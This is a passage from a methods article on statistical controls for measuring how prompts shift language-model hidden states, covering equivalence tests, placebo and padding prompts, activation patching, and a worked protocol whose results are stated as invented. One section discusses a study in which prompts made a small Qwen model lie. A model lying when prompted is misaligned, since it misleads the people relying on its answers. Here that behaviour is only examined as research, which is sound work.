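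Shuffling can also test whether a prompt has a larger effect than a placebo. The researcher randomly swaps the labels "prompt" and "placebo" within each input and recalculates the average difference. Gröger and colleagues warn that shuffling is valid only if the items are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Tokens from one text, or several questions from one conversation, are not independent, so the researcher should swap the labels for the whole conversation at once.

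### Why "no significant change" is not "no disturbance"

Usama and Chang call the effect of safety prompts statistically indistinguishable from that of minimal prompts, because comparing the two gave a p-value of 1.000. This is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because they used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and caps the result at 1. If they corrected for all ten pairs of prompt categories, any original p-value of 0.1 or more would appear as 1.000.

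A confidence interval is more informative. Safety prompts changed 7.3 percent of layers on average and minimal prompts 4.9 percent, a difference of 2.4 points. If this difference varied between the 14 models with a standard deviation of 6 points, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average difference would run from −0.4 to 5.2 points. The data would then be compatible both with no difference and with safety prompts changing twice as many layers as minimal prompts.

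Researchers can support a claim of no meaningful difference with an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they choose a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter. They conclude that two conditions are equivalent if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a difference below −m and the other against a difference above +m. In the example, the prompts would count as equivalent with a margin of 6 points but not with a margin of 5.

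Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None came with a preset margin for how much worse the compressed model could perform. Singh also compared two ways of compressing one model on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1 percent of the answers were right with one method and wrong with the other, and the reverse was true for 8.5 percent. Researchers should report how many answers switched as well as the change in accuracy.

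The share of answers that switch between right and wrong also determines how many items an equivalence test needs. If that share is q and the true difference in accuracy is zero, a test with an 80 percent chance of success needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × q / m²

items. With q at 17.7 percent and a margin of 2 points, n is about 3,780. Singh gives 2,730, using 0.84 in place of 1.28. The lower value is too optimistic, because the estimate can miss the margin on either side, so each side can account for only half of the 20 percent chance of failure.

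A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether 12 models performed equivalently in the two languages, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 passed, although ordinary significance tests detected differences of at most 4.8 points in four of them.

The choice of margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight models in the same tier, because the gap between that tier and another was 30 to 48 points. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe with a margin of 0.03, twice the tolerance it allowed for differences between the best layers. A margin based on such a tolerance shows that a difference is close to the limits of the measure, but not whether it affects what the model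 does. Nobody has established how large a fall in CKA would matter for behaviour in general, so for most purposes a margin on a task score or on the log-odds of an answer is better.

### Placebo prompts

Any text placed before an input changes the later states, so a prompt's effect can far exceed the noise for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, measured how much of the shift a placebo reproduces in 12 models classifying Ukrainian news. The few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, were five to eight times as long as the prompts without examples. Ovcharov measured the cosine drift at the position where the answer begins, first with real examples and then with random text of the same length.

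In Llama 3.3 70B, the drift was 0.319 with real examples and 0.252 with random text, so random text produced 79 percent as much. In Granite 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.610 and 0.087, or 14 percent. Ovcharov's abstract gives a range of 40 to 79 percent, but in the paper's table only three of the 12 models were above 40 percent. The share still varied so much between models that readers can infer little about how much the examples' content matters from the drift with real examples alone.

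Ovcharov subtracts the second drift from the first and finds that models with a larger difference gained more from the examples, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models. Leaving out Granite lowers the correlation to 0.50. Total drift reportedly had no such relation to the gain, but the correlation quoted for it is not a rank correlation. The published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.42 for total drift, and ten models are too few to rule out that the gap between 0.42 and 0.65 is due to chance.

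Subtracting the placebo's drift from the real prompt's drift can also misstate the effect of the content. If a and b are the displacements due to the prompt's length and content, the squared magnitude of their sum is |a|² + |b|² + 2(a · b). Subtracting |a|² leaves |b|² only if the two displacements are perpendicular. If the content partly reverses the effect of the length, the remainder is less than |b|². Researchers can avoid this by measuring the displacement directly from the placebo run to the run with the real prompt.

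Random text is also an unusual input, as Ovcharov acknowledges, and may disturb a model in ways that ordinary text of the same length would not. A placebo that matches the prompt's form is more convincing. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to stop models from inferring correlations that aren't there with a placebo reminder of similar length, which told the model to consider both groups and answer clearly. The placebo changed the model's internal features less, or less consistently, than the real reminder did, so neither added length nor the general form of an instruction can fully explain the effect.

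### Padding against prompts that work

Aleksandrov and colleagues made the most thorough comparison between a placebo and prompts that improve a model's performance. Gemma 2 2B labeled online comments with any of five categories, such as insult or threat. They improved on a basic baseline instruction in three ways. GEPA, an automatic search, rewrote the instruction in ordinary language. Prompt tuning added learned vectors to the input, and prefix tuning supplied learned vectors to attention at every layer. With label order ignored, the score rose from 0.61 to about 0.66 with GEPA, 0.80 with prompt tuning and 0.81 with prefix tuning. The placebo, length-matched padding, lowered the score.

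The table shows the share of the movement common to all comments and the cosine between the baseline and changed states. The centred cosine is calculated after subtracting each condition's average from its states.

| Added context | Common movement, layer 6 | Common movement, layer 18 | Raw cosine, layer 18 | Centred cosine, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 96% | 64% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Prompt tuning | 97% | 57% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
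| Prefix tuning | 98% | 68% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Padding | 95% | 48% | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Padding produced the same general pattern as the other methods, with nearly all the movement shared at layer 6 and much less at layer 18. After subtracting the average at layer 18, the remaining movement was spread over about 500 directions for padding and 476 to 573 for the other methods. Neither the pattern of shared movement nor the number of directions can therefore identify a prompt that works.

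Aleksandrov and colleagues conclude that a padding prompt reproduces the distance effects of adaptation, but padding moved the states much less than the other methods did. Its centred cosine drift was 0.15, about half of GEPA's and less than a fifth of prefix tuning's. The better argument against using distance to measure usefulness is that distance doesn't track the score. Padding moved the states and made the model worse, while prompt and prefix tuning had nearly equal scores at very different distances. The padding also can't match all three methods in length, because GEPA's instruction has about 1,850 tokens, prompt tuning added 500 vectors here, and prefix tuning adds no positions to the residual stream.

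Linear probes trained to read the correct labels from baseline states scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on those states, but only between 0.16 and 0.73 on states from the three adapted models. New probes trained on the adapted models' states scored between 0.74 and 0.80, so the labels were still linearly readable. Padding also lowers the baseline probes' scores, so a drop in those scores is not evidence that a prompt has changed how the model does the task.

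### From movement to behaviour

To find out which part of the movement affects the output, Aleksandrov and colleagues added the average displacement to the baseline state at the last position of the prompt. For prefix tuning, this recovered 1.9 percent of the improvement in score, the same as a random vector of equal length. For GEPA, the average displacement recovered 2.3 percent and the random vector 2.4 percent.

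This test is weaker than the close match suggests. GEPA's improvement was so small that the 95 percent confidence interval for the recovered share runs from −12 to 17 percent, so a modest contribution is still possible. The added vectors were also only 5 to 20 percent as long as the state, whereas a cosine of 0.50 means a state has moved by at least 87 percent of its length. Two further experiments strengthen the conclusion. Adding the full average displacement at the last layer lowered the score below the baseline for all six adapted models tested. A constant vector trained to imitate prompt or prefix tuning also did not beat the baseline.

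The displacement for each individual input was far more effective. Aleksandrov and colleagues took two of the adapted conditions, a source S and a target T, and added the difference between their states for the same comment to the source run at layer 20. They then let the remaining layers run and measured how much closer the next-token distribution had come to the target's:

R = 1 − Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_patched) / Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S),

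where both sums run over all the comments. R is 1 if the patched outputs match the target's exactly, 0 if they are no closer than before, and negative if they are farther away. Averaged over both directions, R was 0.92 between GEPA and prompt tuning and 0.83 between GEPA and prefix tuning. The patch thus closed 83 to 92 percent of the KL gap.

These values need careful interpretation because adding the difference between the source and target states to the source state copies the target state into the source run. Doing this after the last layer would always give an R of exactly 1, and only five layers follow the patched one. R falls short of 1 because those layers can still attend to the source run's earlier positions. The result shows that by layer 20, the state at the patched position contains most of what distinguishes the next-token predictions. It doesn't show which features of the state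 matter or how the prompt produced them.

More restricted versions are more informative. When Aleksandrov and colleagues transferred only the 128 sparse-autoencoder features that had changed most, R was 0.69 and 0.54. They also trained a linear map with a constant term to predict each input's displacement using only its baseline state, so the test used nothing from the target run. Adding the predicted displacements while the model generated whole answers recovered up to 89 percent of the improvement from prompt tuning and 79 percent from prefix tuning. The map has 5.3 million parameters and was trained to imitate the adapted model, so it may produce the same output through a different mechanism.

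All of these measurements come from one small model and one classification task. The same study includes two larger mixture-of-experts models, but for those it mainly measures which experts process each token. The patching result concerns only the first token of the answer. It is unknown whether padding would account for as much of the movement in a larger model or in a long conversation.

### Evidence about the property itself

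A shift can pass the placebo test and affect behaviour but still not concern the property the researcher is studying. *Rift* (2026) reports that the states of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model vary along more directions when a prompt makes it lie. The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, however, and padding the honest ones with neutral filler raised their score on this measure from 0.160 to 0.179. Length therefore explains about a quarter of the gap between the honest prompts and the lying prompts, which scored 0.238. The two groups remained perfectly separable after the padding.

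*Rift* attributes the rest to deception, but the lying prompts, unlike the filler, were also role-play instructions. A control that told the model to play a character who answers truthfully would separate the two explanations. Martorell and Bianchi used a similar control. Their placebo question, about the length of a reply, produced as large a gap as their question about feelings, which showed that most of the gap didn't depend on the topic.

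How a change affects behaviour can also matter. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered a model towards positive or negative feeling while it described different zones, then had it choose between them. Steering changed the choice, but so did replaying the descriptions without steering, so the text alone was enough to influence it. The study also found an effect through hidden states. A probing question can likewise affect behaviour through both hidden states and text, since the model's answer remains in the text.

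### A worked protocol

Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate its mood from 0 to 9 during a conversation and wants to know whether this changes its answer to a multiple-choice question several turns later. All the results in this example are invented.

1. **Set the margin.** In a pilot, telling the model to hurry lowers its accuracy by 10 points. The researcher decides that a change of less than 2 points, a fifth of that effect, would not matter.
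2. **Calculate the sample size.** In the pilot, 6 percent of answers switch between right and wrong. The formula gives about 1,280 conversations, so the researcher prepares 1,300, each ending in a different question.
3. **Create five versions of each conversation.** One has no added text, and another repeats it with different batching. The third contains the mood question and the model's rating. The fourth contains a placebo question in the same format, asking how many sentences the last reply had. The fifth tells the model to hurry. All the later text is the same in every version.
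4. **Check the alignment.** States before the added text should match to within the numerical noise, and the later tokens should be identical.
5. **Measure the final question.** The researcher records displacement and movement along a mood direction at one layer chosen in the pilot, along with KL and accuracy at the answer.
6. **Compare the mood question with the placebo.** The researcher does this within each conversation, shuffling the two labels to test the difference.

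The instruction to hurry is a positive control. If the experiment failed to detect its effect, finding no effect of the mood question would be weak evidence that the question has none.

The distance between the added question and the final one also matters. Xiang found that in trained models, beyond the first layers, the displacement between two prompts shrank roughly in proportion to t^−0.55 to t^−0.7, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. At that rate, the displacement at 1,024 tokens would be 5 to 10 percent of its size at 16 tokens. A researcher who tests only a distant question could miss a large effect on the next reply, so the protocol should include several distances. Xiang used the same passages after every prompt, and the later text is also held constant here. In a free conversation, changed wording could make the effect last longer.

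| Compared with the first baseline run | Repeated baseline | Placebo question | Mood question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | 0.4% | 12% | 13% |
| Mean KL at the answer (nats) | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| Movement along mood direction (standard deviations between ordinary conversations) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Answers that became wrong | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Answers that became right | 3 | 35 | 36 |

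The mood question clearly moved the states by more than the noise, but the placebo question moved them nearly as far. Most of the displacement and KL divergence therefore came from adding a question of any kind.

After the mood question, the model gave 6 fewer correct answers out of 1,300, a fall of 0.5 percentage points. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to +0.7, within the 2-point margin, so the researcher can conclude that the question didn't meaningfully change accuracy. With the same rates in only 200 conversations, the interval would run from −3.3 to +2.4. The change would still not be statistically significant, but the researcher could no longer rule out a meaningful effect.

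Individual answers were less stable than the accuracy suggests. After the mood question, 78 answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 73 after the placebo and 6 in the repeated baseline. Both questions disturbed the results if the researcher needs each answer to match what the model would have given without an interruption. To test whether the model's replies to the questions contributed to the switching, the researcher could replace every rating with the same number and rerun the conversations.

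The movement along the mood direction was specific to the mood question, exceeding the placebo's by 0.28 standard deviations (90 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.34). The question left accuracy almost unchanged but, if the mood direction has passed its own controls, altered the later reading of mood. A researcher who plans to measure mood again in the same conversation should therefore ask the question in a copy of it.
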